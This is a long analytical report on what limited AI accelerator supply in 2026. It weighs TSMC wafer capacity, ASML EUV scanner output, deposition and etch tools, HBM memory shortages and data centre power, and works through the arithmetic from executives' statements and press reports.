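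These measures helped TSMC exceed its own expectations. In April it forecast revenue growth of more than 30% for 2026, and in July slightly over 40%. By October it was on course for 44%, according to *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026). That is about 11% more revenue than 30% growth would have brought (1.44 ÷ 1.30). Prices and the start of N2 account for some of the difference, so the extra wafers probably came to less than a tenth of output. They help, but they can't close a gap that Wei still called very big in July.

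### What TSMC and its customers say

Wei conceded in June 2026 that demand had outstripped supply and called the year's growth "insane", but he did not present wafers as the only shortage. Wang reports that Wei also listed memory, packaging, testing, cooling and power among the things AI needs, and said that supply restrictions "are everywhere". TSMC was short of chipmaking tools, a complaint that Wei repeated in December in front of the toolmakers' chief executives, according to *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026). In June he expected supply and demand to balance eventually, because companies would not want to suffer for a third year. A month later he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030.

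Broadcom's position has changed more. In December 2025 it saw no constraints at TSMC's 3- or 2-nanometre processes, according to Converge Digest's *Broadcom posts record Q4 as AI growth accelerates*. A year later, EconoTimes reported that Broadcom needed more wafers. This fits a shortage that developed during 2026, as the new accelerators reached volume production.

Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, also pointed to constraints other than chip supply. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes him as saying in September 2026, "We can ship significantly more." He wondered whether customers could deploy the chips, and said the forecast allowed for the availability of data centre sites as well as supply constraints. KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital* reports that in October he named capital as the biggest constraint.

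Tan may have meant that Broadcom had reserved enough wafers to beat a deliberately modest forecast, which could still be too few to make everything customers wanted by December. Even so, his remark is good evidence that at least one large buyer of TSMC's wafers was worried about more than finished chips that autumn. EconoTimes doesn't quote anyone at Broadcom on the wafer shortage, so Tan's words deserve more weight than its report.

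AMD sounded more confident. In October its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company planned to increase chip supply substantially in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026). On 4 December AMD (2026) announced that it would make its newest server processors on TSMC's 2-nanometre process in Arizona and later use A14, the next process. Su was speaking at TSMC's groundbreaking ceremony, where she was unlikely to complain about supply. But a company that plans to sell many more chips in 2027 has presumably secured most of the wafers already, so the shortage doesn't affect every customer equally.

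### Moving to 2 nanometres

N2 entered high-volume production at the end of 2025 and should reach 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 110,000 by mid-2027, according to 정. It is a real addition to supply, but large accelerators are a poor choice for a new process. If defects are scattered at random,

yield of a large die = (yield of a small die)^(large area ÷ small area).

If 80% of 100-square-millimetre phone processors work, only 17% (0.8^8) of 800-square-millimetre accelerator dies would work. Once the phone processors' yield reaches 95%, the accelerators' yield is 66%. Designers reduce this gap by including spare circuits and switching off faulty parts, but it is still large enough to explain why phone makers are usually the first to use a new process.

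AMD avoids the problem by splitting its accelerator into smaller dies. Its MI400 has compute dies on N2 but still needs N3 for other dies. For most AI companies, N2 will help sooner by freeing N3 capacity as phone makers move to N2. But Chen reported that N2 was also in short supply in September, and new N2 lines need the same kinds of buildings and machines as new N3 lines.

### Keeping older designs

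Nvidia can keep making Blackwell, which uses a 4-nanometre process from TSMC's 5-nanometre family. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin throughout 2026, so this substitute is already in heavy use. It works well because the design, production lines and racks already exist.

The 5-nanometre family was still TSMC's largest source of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, at 33%. But each tool that TSMC converts to N3 leaves fewer tools for making Blackwell chips, and TrendForce expects 3-nanometre capacity to overtake 5- and 4-nanometre capacity by the end of 2026. Older chips also do less work per watt and per package, so if packaging, memory or electricity is short as well, a company gets more computing from its limited supply by using newer dies.

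### Samsung and Intel

Samsung already runs a 2-nanometre process, but its yield was around 60% in June 2026, according to Sohail. If that figure refers to a phone-sized die, the formula gives a yield of under 2% (0.6^8) for a die eight times as large. The actual yield would be higher because defects cluster and designers build in spare circuits. Samsung would still need much higher yields to make large accelerator dies economically.

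Changing manufacturer is also slow. Wei said in July that it takes about five years to learn a company's technology, run test chips, prepare capacity and reach volume, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Since designers finalise most chips only one to three years ahead, a customer who has already done the early work could probably move sooner. Tesla has done this by preparing its AI5 and AI6 chips for both Samsung and TSMC, which takes more engineering work because a design for one company's transistors can't be made on another's production lines. Samsung has also won some data centre work from Nvidia, according to Chiam and colleagues.

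Intel has strong support from the US government, and American chip designers may win political favour by using it. But AI chipmakers have so far shown more interest in Intel's packaging than in its wafers. Intel also buys N3 wafers from TSMC for its Lunar Lake and Arrow Lake PC processors. If it makes the successors in its own fabs, TSMC can sell those wafers to AI customers, who would gain N3 supply without moving any designs to Intel.

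## Do lithography machines and other fab tools set the ceiling?

TSMC can't fill its new fabs without ASML's EUV scanners. A chipmaker with money, land and a finished cleanroom still can't produce chips until its machines arrive. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argues that ASML will be the limit on the growth of AI compute by 2028 or 2029.

### How a scanner prints a layer

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light in older scanners, so it can draw much finer lines. Patel explains in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the light source releases tiny droplets of tin, and a laser hits each one three times. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes it give off EUV light.

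Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even a very good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten mirrors (0.7^10). The scanner's speed therefore depends heavily on the power of its light source.

The light reflects off the mask and exposes one reticle-sized field of the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions during the exposure, and then the wafer shifts to the next field. A wafer holds about 80 fields. At 75 wafers an hour, the speed Patel assumes, the scanner spends 48 seconds on each wafer.

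Each EUV pass prints one layer, so an N3 wafer needs about 20 passes. DUV scanners print the other 50 or so layers.

### Why ASML can't quickly double its output

A scanner has four main parts. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, and a site in Connecticut makes the stage that carries the mask. The wafer stage and the optics come from Europe, where the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Patel recalls that each scanner has 18 mirrors, so 65 scanners a year need fewer than 1,200. That is too few for mass production, and a small error in a mirror's curve or coating makes it useless. The work needs specialists whom Zeiss can't train quickly.

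Suppliers also need early notice of demand. In 2025 ASML had Zeiss prepare for far fewer immersion scanners, the most advanced type of DUV machine, than customers turned out to want. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in July 2026 that output was therefore low in the first half of the year, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML needed until the second half to make up for the bad forecast, and it expected to ship about 130 of these scanners in 2026, no more than the year before, despite the boom.

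Patel thinks the whole supply chain has this problem. Chip companies remember earlier booms that ended badly, so each one plans for slightly less than its customers ask for. If four companies in a row each prepare for 90% of what the previous one wants, the last prepares for only 66% of the original demand (0.9^4).

### From scanners to gigawatts

In March 2026 Patel estimated how much AI compute the world's scanners could support. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers of the 5-nanometre family and 170,000 memory wafers. Patel converts these into EUV passes, then into scanners. The arithmetic holds up:

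| Step | Patel's figure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for the N3 wafers | 1.1 million | 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million |
| Passes for all the wafers | about 2 million | leaves 0.9 million for memory and 5 nm |
| Scanners needed for a gigawatt a year | about 3.5 | 2 million ÷ (75 × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime) = 3.4 |
| Scanners by the end of 2030 | 700 | 250–300 existing + about 430 new = 680–730 |
| Gigawatts a year | 200 | 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 |

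Patel doesn't say how the 0.9 million passes divide between 5-nanometre and memory wafers. If each 5-nanometre wafer needed as many passes as an N3 wafer, the 5-nanometre wafers would account for 120,000. The other 780,000 would come to four or five passes per memory wafer, which is plausible for current memory.

The 3.5 scanners cost about $1.2 billion at Patel's price of $300–400 million each, while the data centre they supply costs about $50 billion. The scanners are reusable, so in ten years they could print the chips for ten such data centres. KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* puts the price of a scanner at $200 million, which would widen the gap.

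Price therefore does little to discourage buyers. If ASML doubled its prices, a gigawatt of data centre would cost roughly 2% more. Many cheap parts are essential and easy to buy, so scanners' small share of the cost doesn't show that they are scarce. Patel's comparison is worrying because ASML can't quickly turn extra money into more scanners.

### What the 200 gigawatts assume

Patel said himself that the figure holds only "assuming it's all allocated to AI, which it's not". The scanners also print phone and PC processors, and memory for every kind of device. With AI's share included, the calculation becomes

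gigawatts a year = scanners × passes per scanner per year × AI's share ÷ passes per gigawatt.

The table below starts from 700 scanners and changes the other assumptions. Its first line is slightly above 200 because it uses 3.4 scanners, which Patel rounds up to 3.5.

| Assumption | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures, all scanners serving AI | 207 |
| AI gets half of the scanner time | 103 |
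| AI gets a quarter | 52 |
| 100 wafers an hour instead of 75 | 276 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 414 |
| 25 EUV layers per N3 wafer instead of 20 | 182 |
| Two more EUV layers per memory wafer | 177 |
| Half the time, 100 wafers an hour, and both increases in layers | 106 |

Scanner speed is the most uncertain of these. *光刻机巨头CEO，发声* (黄, 2026) reports that ASML's current model can process 230 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure of 75. Operating conditions explain some of the gap. Manufacturers quote speeds for a standard amount of light, but chipmakers often use more to get cleaner patterns, which slows the scanner. Older scanners are also slower, and scanners sometimes have to wait for wafers. Patel's figure may therefore be a fair average for the machines in use today, but it is probably too low for 2030 because Patel leaves out speed improvements for simplicity.

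Adding a layer to memory wafers takes more scanner time than adding one to N3 wafers, because a gigawatt needs three times as many memory wafers. Memory makers are adding EUV layers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that they are replacing several DUV exposures with a single EUV exposure because it costs less.

By a rough estimate, AI uses a little over a third of the world's EUV capacity. The 250 to 300 EUV scanners that existed in March 2026 could support about 81 gigawatts a year if they all served AI. By the previous section's estimate, AI companies were due to get about 1.1 million N3 wafers in 2026, enough for 20 gigawatts at 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. The estimate of AI's share assumes that accelerators on older processes add another ten gigawatts, for a total of 30.

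By this measure, the total number of scanners doesn't yet limit supply. TSMC's entire N3 output in 2026, about 1.9 million wafers, needs about 65 scanners at Patel's speed, less than a quarter of those in use. But most of the others are in memory fabs, in Samsung's and Intel's fabs, or on TSMC's lines for other processes. To make N3 wafers with a scanner from a memory fab, a company would have to move it and build the rest of an N3 line around it.

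New EUV scanners matter more than the total number because chipmakers can still choose where to put the new ones. TSMC reportedly plans to add capacity for 30,000 N3 wafers and 20,000 N2 wafers a month between the end of 2026 and mid-2027. If N2 needs as many EUV passes as N3, TSMC would need about 20 more scanners in that half-year, an annual rate of 40. ASML is shipping about 65 to all its customers in 2026, and almost half of its system sales in the second quarter were to memory makers. At that annual rate, TSMC alone would need more scanners than all makers of logic chips normally get.

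If each scanner processed 150 wafers an hour, TSMC would need only half as many, and it can also move scanners over from its 5-nanometre lines. Whether scanners limit TSMC in 2027 therefore depends largely on how fast they run in its fabs, and TSMC doesn't publish that figure.

### ASML plans to grow faster than Patel expected

Patel expected ASML to make a little over 100 scanners a year by 2030, even with a very aggressive expansion. ASML's plans soon went beyond that. In April it planned at least 60 EUV scanners for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65, planned 30% more for 2027 and said it was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual output to about 110. KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reported in September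 that ASML was looking for ways to exceed that figure. By October ASML was considering perhaps a dozen more.

| Year | Patel's forecast, March 2026 | ASML's plan, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | about 70 | about 65 |
| 2027 | about 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | about 87, if growth is steady | 110, perhaps about 122 |
| 2030 | slightly over 100 | no figure yet |

These are all standard scanners. ASML also makes a few of a newer type, High-NA, which prints finer patterns but costs more.

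If ASML reaches 122 scanners a year in 2028 and then stops growing, it will deliver about 516 from 2026 to 2030, compared with 430 in Patel's forecast. About 790 would then be in use instead of 700, or 13% more. Patel was wrong by at least two years about when ASML would make 100 scanners a year, but that error changes the 2030 estimate much less than a different scanner speed would.

ASML is also making each scanner faster. Dassen said the 30% increase for 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the scanners shipped in 2026, because customers would get better models. The next model, due in 2027, handles 260 wafers an hour, but ASML will ship few before 2028. A more powerful light source should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031. If speeds in fabs rise in proportion, Patel's 75 wafers an hour would become 108 on the 2031 machines.

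In October, Fouquet said ASML's planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030.

Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, notes that the shortfall is based on customers' forecasts, which can still change. Chipmakers that fear a shortage also have a reason to ask for more scanners than they need, which ASML tries to limit by demanding large down payments. Even a real shortfall at ASML wouldn't necessarily reduce AI compute, because the customer who goes without might have made phone chips, or packaging plants might have lacked the capacity for the extra dies.

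### What limits ASML itself

Fouquet told investors in October that ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, were not the limiting factor. This seems to contradict Patel, who expects the mirrors and light sources to be hard to scale up. ASML has an interest in reassuring investors, but Fouquet and Patel may both be right. The trouble with immersion scanners suggests that Zeiss can keep up with a plan if it hears about it early enough, but it might still be unable to double its output in a year.

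If suppliers aren't the limit, ASML's own assembly halls probably are. Fouquet said in July that both planned increases would use existing cleanrooms. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that construction of a second major campus in Eindhoven began on 8 September, but KSL doesn't expect its first phase to open before 2029.

Until then ASML has to build more scanners in the same space, mainly by assembling each one faster:

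scanners per year = scanners under assembly ÷ years each one takes.

If ASML cuts the assembly time by a fifth, the same halls can produce 25% more scanners (1 ÷ 0.8). ASML could then plausibly make another dozen in 2028 without a new building, provided it has the staff and its suppliers get enough notice.

### Upgrades and the wait after delivery

Before an ASML scanner can print useful wafers, workers have to take it apart, ship it on many planes, reassemble it at the fab and test it, which Patel says takes many months. If this and the final adjustments take six months, the first finished accelerators are ready after 50 weeks, because processing the first wafer takes another 14 weeks and turning it into accelerators takes ten more.

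A scanner that ASML ships at the end of 2028 will therefore add little compute before the end of 2029. The delay also lowers Patel's figure for 2030, which counts about 100 scanners that ASML would ship that year. Without them, the remaining 600 scanners would support about 170 gigawatts, even if all 600 served AI.

Upgrading scanners already in fabs avoids most of this wait. Engineers install new parts or software that let a scanner expose more wafers an hour. Making 275 scanners 10% faster would add as much capacity as 27 new ones, or about five months of ASML's output in 2026. The upgrades would need no more cleanroom space.

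ASML's sales of service and upgrades beat its forecast by about €300 million in the second quarter of 2026. In a video interview, ASML (2026) attributed this to customers wanting more output from the machines they already had. In the third quarter these sales reached €3.3 billion, more than a quarter of its total sales. That figure includes ordinary maintenance, so it doesn't measure how much capacity the upgrades added.

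### Deposition and etch tools

Faster scanners help only if the machines around them can keep up. Deposition tools coat the wafer with a thin film, such as metal or insulator, and etching tools remove the parts of the film that the printed pattern leaves unprotected. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research are major makers of these tools and compete with Japan's Tokyo Electron.

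The tool with the least capacity limits output inside a fab too, so a missing etcher can hold up a line of scanners that cost far more. TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) says that Applied Materials is reportedly working through a backlog. There are no public figures for Applied Materials' or Lam's output that would allow a calculation like Patel's.

Other fab tools are less likely than lithography scanners to set a lasting ceiling because they are smaller and simpler, and several companies compete to make them. But a chipmaker can't switch suppliers mid-production without retesting the process, so competition helps a new fab more than an existing one.

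Scanners and etchers can also partly replace each other. A chipmaker can split one fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them with DUV scanners, but each coarser pattern needs its own etching and often its own deposition. If TSMC cut N3 from 20 EUV layers to 18 in this way, a gigawatt of Rubin would need about 5% fewer EUV passes. Memory makers could also slow their move to EUV. Either step would save EUV scanner time but increase demand for immersion DUV scanners, deposition tools and etchers, so it wouldn't help if those tools were also in short supply.

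### Do late tools explain TSMC's shortage?

TSMC and ASML both changed what they said about the limits on supply during 2026. In January ASML said that its EUV shipments for the year would depend mainly on how quickly customers' new fabs were ready, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In April Fouquet promised shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means".

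C.C. Wei of TSMC complained in June that chipmaking tools were in short supply. A month later, KSL reports, TSMC said it did not expect the supply of equipment to constrain its expansion. On 4 December, Wei said at the Arizona groundbreaking that TSMC had invited its equipment suppliers "because they did not give us enough tools". 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026) reports that he singled out executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam and told customers to pressure them instead of TSMC.

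| Date in 2026 | Company | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January | ASML | Shipments depend mainly on customers' fabs being ready |
| June | TSMC | Tools are short |
| July | ASML | Capacity is there to meet demand |
| July | TSMC | Tools should not constrain expansion |
| October | ASML | Supply will fall short in 2027 and 2028 |
| December | TSMC | There are too few wafers because there are too few tools |

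Wei was joking, but he ended seriously, saying that TSMC kept expanding and that the suppliers "continue to be short of delivery". He also had a reason to say so, since TSMC's customers had spent the year asking for wafers it didn't have.

A change in TSMC's plans explains much of the conflict. Jeffrey Hou, a senior vice president, said in September that TSMC's forecast of its equipment purchases for 2026 had nearly doubled within months. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Boom Strains AI Supply* (2026) reports that the forecast had reached 1.5 times the original by the first quarter and 1.9 times by July. A supplier that had prepared for the first increase could meet only 79% of the July figure (1.5 ÷ 1.9). TSMC was building nearly 20 fabs at once, four or five times its usual number, and suppliers were short of workers as well as tools.

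The toolmakers may therefore have delivered what TSMC originally ordered but not what it later wanted. TSMC left its 2026 spending plan unchanged on 15 October, which fits this reading, because it would probably have lowered the figure if tools had been arriving far behind schedule. If so, TSMC could have meant in July that it expected enough tools for the plan it had already announced, and Wei's complaint in December could refer to the much larger amount customers wanted.

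The timing also makes it unlikely that late tools caused most of the 2026 wafer shortage. ASML's warning is about 2027 and 2028. Scanners take about a year to affect the supply of accelerators, so to help in 2026 they would have had to arrive in 2025 or very early 2026. At that time, ASML was still waiting for customers to finish their fabs. TSMC had started too few buildings in 2023 and 2024, so it would have had no room for most extra scanners.

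From 2027 the order may reverse, with cleanrooms finished before their machines are available. TSMC's second Arizona fab could be an early case, since builders finished it months before its first machines were due. That gap alone doesn't prove the tools were late, because workers still have to fit out a finished building. Better evidence would be a fab that misses its production date with everything in place except its scanners or etchers. The first such case could be the new Tainan fab, which is the next to start N3 production.

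## Could memory or electricity be scarcer than both racks and logic wafers?

Memory and electricity were both short in 2026, and neither is clearly part of rack assembly or logic wafer fabrication. A new N3 fab with all its scanners installed would not add any accelerators if there were no memory to package with the dies, and a finished rack cannot run without power.

### How makers build HBM

HBM is made of DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron print DRAM dies on memory wafers, using EUV scanners for some of the layers. For HBM, they also make copper-filled holes in the dies, like those in an interposer, grind the dies thin and stack eight or twelve of them on a base die. A shortage of HBM could therefore begin in either wafer fabrication or packaging.

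Designers accept this trouble because stacking makes the memory fast. By Patel's figures, each of the 2,048 connections in an HBM4 stack carries about 10 gigabits a second, so the whole stack carries about 2,560 gigabytes a second (2,048 × 10 ÷ 8). Ordinary DRAM along the same length of the processor's edge would supply 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. Even at the higher figure, a GPU would have a twentieth of its normal bandwidth and would spend most of its time waiting for data, so ordinary DRAM is a poor substitute when HBM is scarce.

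HBM also uses about three times the wafer capacity of ordinary DRAM for each bit, according to Chiam and colleagues, who expect nearly four times with HBM4. The copper-filled holes and the wide interface take up area that could have held memory cells, and one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. Suppose an HBM die needs twice the area per bit of ordinary DRAM and each of 12 layers attaches successfully 97% of the time. Then 69% of stacks work (0.97^12), and each usable bit takes 2 ÷ 0.69 = 2.9 times the area. HBM4 has twice as many connections as the previous generation, which pushes the ratio up.

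Each accelerator also carries more memory. Rubin has 50% more HBM than the first Blackwell GPUs, and Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much as Rubin. AMD's MI400 has 50% more than the MI350. Amazon and Google are moving from eight dies per stack to twelve. If memory per accelerator grows by half and HBM's wafer area per bit rises from three times that of standard DRAM to four times, each accelerator needs twice as many memory wafers (1.5 × 4 ÷ 3).

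The CPUs in the rack need memory too. Each Vera CPU has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, three times as much as its predecessor, so the 36 CPUs in a Vera Rubin rack have about 55,000 gigabytes. The rack's 72 GPUs have about 21,000 gigabytes of HBM, which takes as much wafer area as 62,000 to 83,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM therefore accounts for 40–47% of the rack's memory silicon.

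### How short is HBM?

On 28 October 2026, SK Hynix reported that long-term agreements covered more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. It warned that the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) adds that 14 customers had signed such agreements, up from ten a quarter earlier, and that requests for HBM were more than twice what the company could ship. Other makers seem to have no more capacity to spare. Han's *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (2026) reported in August that memory makers had already settled much of their 2027 allocation.

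Memory makers' reports that they are sold out are weaker evidence of scarcity than they sound. SK Hynix had sold all its HBM since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily, but CoWoS packaging limited the supply of accelerators that year. Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc* explains that HBM makers increasingly take orders before they produce. A company that works this way will nearly always be sold out. Nervous customers may also over-order memory, as they do scanners, and a memory maker negotiating contracts for 2028 has an incentive to predict that the shortage will last.

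The concessions customers make to get memory are better evidence. Nvidia wanted each HBM4 connection to run at about 11 gigabits a second. In March, Chiam and colleagues said memory makers struggled to reach this speed at acceptable yields, with Micron furthest behind. A stack runs only as fast as its slowest die. If 95% of dies reached the required speed and makers stacked them without sorting, only 54% of 12-die stacks would pass (0.95^12). Makers do sort the dies, but stacking can introduce new faults.

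Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia cut Vera Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13% so that more memory would qualify. That would lower it from 11 gigabits a second to about 9.6. Nexithon is a minor source, so the claim needs confirmation, but if it is right, Nvidia slowed its most important product to get more memory.

The expected end of the shortage has also moved later. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027. By July 2026, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expected 2027 to be the worst year and the shortage to last at least until the end of the decade (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*).

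Memory makers are short of buildings for much the same reason as TSMC. They lost money in 2023 and, Patel says, built no new fabs for several years. The fabs they have started since prices rose won't add much capacity before late 2027 or 2028. They now have the money to build. SK Hynix plans to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, less than half of the 83.3 trillion won operating profit it made in the third quarter alone.

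HBM seems to be short mainly because memory makers lack wafers rather than stacking capacity, although poor yields at high speed make the shortage worse. If stacking were the limit, memory makers would have wafers left over to sell as ordinary DRAM, and its price would fall. But the price of phone memory had roughly tripled, to about $12 a gigabyte, Patel said in March. A wafer shortage supports the view that fabs are harder to expand than assembly lines, but these are memory fabs, and TSMC can't relieve the shortage.

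### When ordinary memory caught up with HBM

HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary DRAM, so memory makers shifted wafers to it. *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix offers bullish outlook after record quarterly profit* (The Star, October 2025) reported that this kind of shift had left less capacity for traditional chips and could lead to a shortage. HBM was still more profitable then, but the gap was closing. By March 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues, margins on ordinary DRAM had come close to those on HBM or passed them, because makers had already agreed their HBM prices for the year.

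Buyers then had to bid for the wafers again. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, cites a Korean newspaper's report that the price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack could rise from $600 to $1,300. The table compares what a memory maker can earn from the wafer area needed for one gigabyte of HBM4.

| Product from the same wafer area | Revenue |
|---|---|
| 1 GB of HBM4 at $600 a stack | $17 |
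| 1 GB of HBM4 at $1,300 a stack | $36 |
| 3–4 GB of ordinary DRAM at $12 a gigabyte | $36–48 |

On these figures, a price rise of over 100% would only bring HBM roughly level with ordinary DRAM. The comparison is crude because it uses a phone memory price from March and leaves out the cost of stacking. Including that cost would make HBM look worse. Han (2026), in *HBM prices set to double in 2027*, also attributes the increase to demand for Rubin, the higher cost of making HBM4, and long-term agreements that tie up DRAM capacity.

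AI companies can afford the higher price of memory. With eight stacks per GPU, an increase of $700 per stack adds about $400,000 to the cost of a 72-GPU rack ($700 × 8 × 72). Vera Rubin racks brought Nvidia roughly $8–10 million each in their first quarter, so a rack would cost about 4–5% more. Phone makers have much less room to absorb higher memory prices.

### Would more N3 wafers help without more HBM?

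If every HBM stack already has a buyer, making more N3 dies doesn't raise accelerator output, because the extra dies can't be used until more memory is available. Chiam and colleagues expected that customers who obtained more logic wafers would soon have to look for more HBM, and would probably have to pay above the contract price for it.

How much memory limits GPU production depends on where the logic wafers come from. In the earlier example, phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers, enough for about 55 million processors, and TSMC made 700,000 Rubin GPUs instead. If phone makers therefore build 55 million fewer phones with 12 gigabytes each, they also free 660 million gigabytes of DRAM. The wafers used for that DRAM could instead yield 165–220 million gigabytes of HBM. At 288 gigabytes per GPU, that is enough for about 570,000 to 760,000 GPUs, so the cancelled phones would free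 roughly as much memory as the 700,000 GPUs need.

But if phone makers move to N2 instead, they free the same N3 wafers and still buy just as much memory. Similarly, a new TSMC fab in Tainan or Arizona would add N3 wafers but no DRAM.

A collapse in consumer electronics sales would free enough wafers to meet only part of the demand for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in shipments would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the bits in 2026's HBM demand. But HBM takes three to four times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would meet only about 20–27% of that demand. The base case was a fall of 10–15%, which memory makers had probably already included in their plans. Memory makers would also need enough equipment to turn the extra wafers into HBM stacks.

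N3 wafers and HBM therefore both come close to limiting accelerator production in 2026. Buyers can get slightly more memory by accepting slower stacks, but large growth in accelerator production requires both logic and memory fabs to expand.

### Finished racks without power

Amazon is the best-documented case of chips sitting idle for lack of electricity. In October 2026 Business Insider reported on internal emails describing Early Rack Receipt, a process under which Amazon takes ownership of racks before its data centres are ready. According to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout*, Amazon expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. Some of its American sites lacked the power to run them, so the racks went to warehouses. A spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice", but one team complained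 that it had no clear forecast for installing them.

Nvidia puts Blackwell systems at $25 billion per gigawatt, so $3 billion buys about 120 megawatts. If every rack waited three months, Amazon would have around 360 megawatts in storage at any time. That is a lot of idle hardware, but under 3% of the 13.9 gigawatts that Amazon's data centres already run on, a figure that 龙玥 (2026), in *媒体爆料*, attributes to the research firm Cleanview. The emails don't include the number of racks that waited or how long they waited.

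These racks are evidence that rack assembly wasn't Amazon's limit, since server makers had already built and delivered them. But they don't show that chips were plentiful. According to 龙玥, competition for Nvidia's GPUs was so fierce that Amazon had to secure racks before it had somewhere to put them. If Amazon could easily have bought the same racks six months later, it would have had little reason to pay for them so early.

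Other reports concern late construction rather than chips in storage. Patel said in March that data centre delays had kept some cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they had promised. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports that after New Mexico's regulators blocked a gas pipeline to a planned site, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a legal claim that events beyond its control might delay a project. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. Goldman Sachs estimated that only half of planned capacity might materialise in the near term.

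That estimate probably overstates the problem, because developers announce many projects they may never finish. Almost half of the American projects come from companies that have never built a data centre. But a buyer whose site is late can't easily rent another one. Data Center World reports that the property firm JLL found a 1% vacancy rate in North America for the third year running.

### Chips produced and chips switched on

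A power shortage leaves chips idle without stopping the factories that make them. The invented figures below are in gigawatts and assume that wafers limit rack production in each of the three years.

| Year | Racks made | Powered space completed | Racks switched on | Racks stored at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | 25 | 27 | 27 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 32 | 0 |

In year 1, wafers limit rack production, but power limits how many racks can run. Another gigawatt of wafers would only put another gigawatt of racks in warehouses, while another gigawatt of powered space would let more racks run without increasing production. By year 3 there is spare powered space, so wafers limit both production and operation. All 75 gigawatts of racks end up running, so the power shortage has delayed compute without reducing the final total.

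The delay reduces production only if customers stop ordering. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted by The Week, warned that AI companies could end up with too many chips and too few places to run them. Nvidia's sales showed little sign that customers were cutting orders. The company reported that data centre revenue in the quarter to 25 October was 110% higher than a year earlier, even though Amazon expected to store racks during those months.

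Rental prices are also consistent with a shortage of running chips. In October an index of rents for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, stood at $6.01 an hour, 40% above its January low and close to the record, according to 龙玥. Racks in a warehouse don't bring rents down because nobody can rent them. However, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published by the end of November, describes a surplus that had built up within weeks. If that surplus spreads, demand will limit compute, and it will matter less which factories limit supply.

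### Can America add power in time?

Patel argues that power won't remain the main bottleneck because there are many ways to generate it. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that most power plant developers want, but data centres can also use aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. Patel counts 16 makers of gas-powered equipment alone. Some of these options cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt, compared with $1,500 for an efficient gas plant. That adds up to $2 billion per gigawatt, about 4% of the cost of a $50 billion data centre, so buyers can afford the less efficient options.

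The existing grid could also supply more power. Utilities build it for the few hours a year when demand peaks, and Patel estimates that batteries and standby plants could free about 20% of it, or 200 gigawatts, for data centres. He admits the regulation would be difficult.

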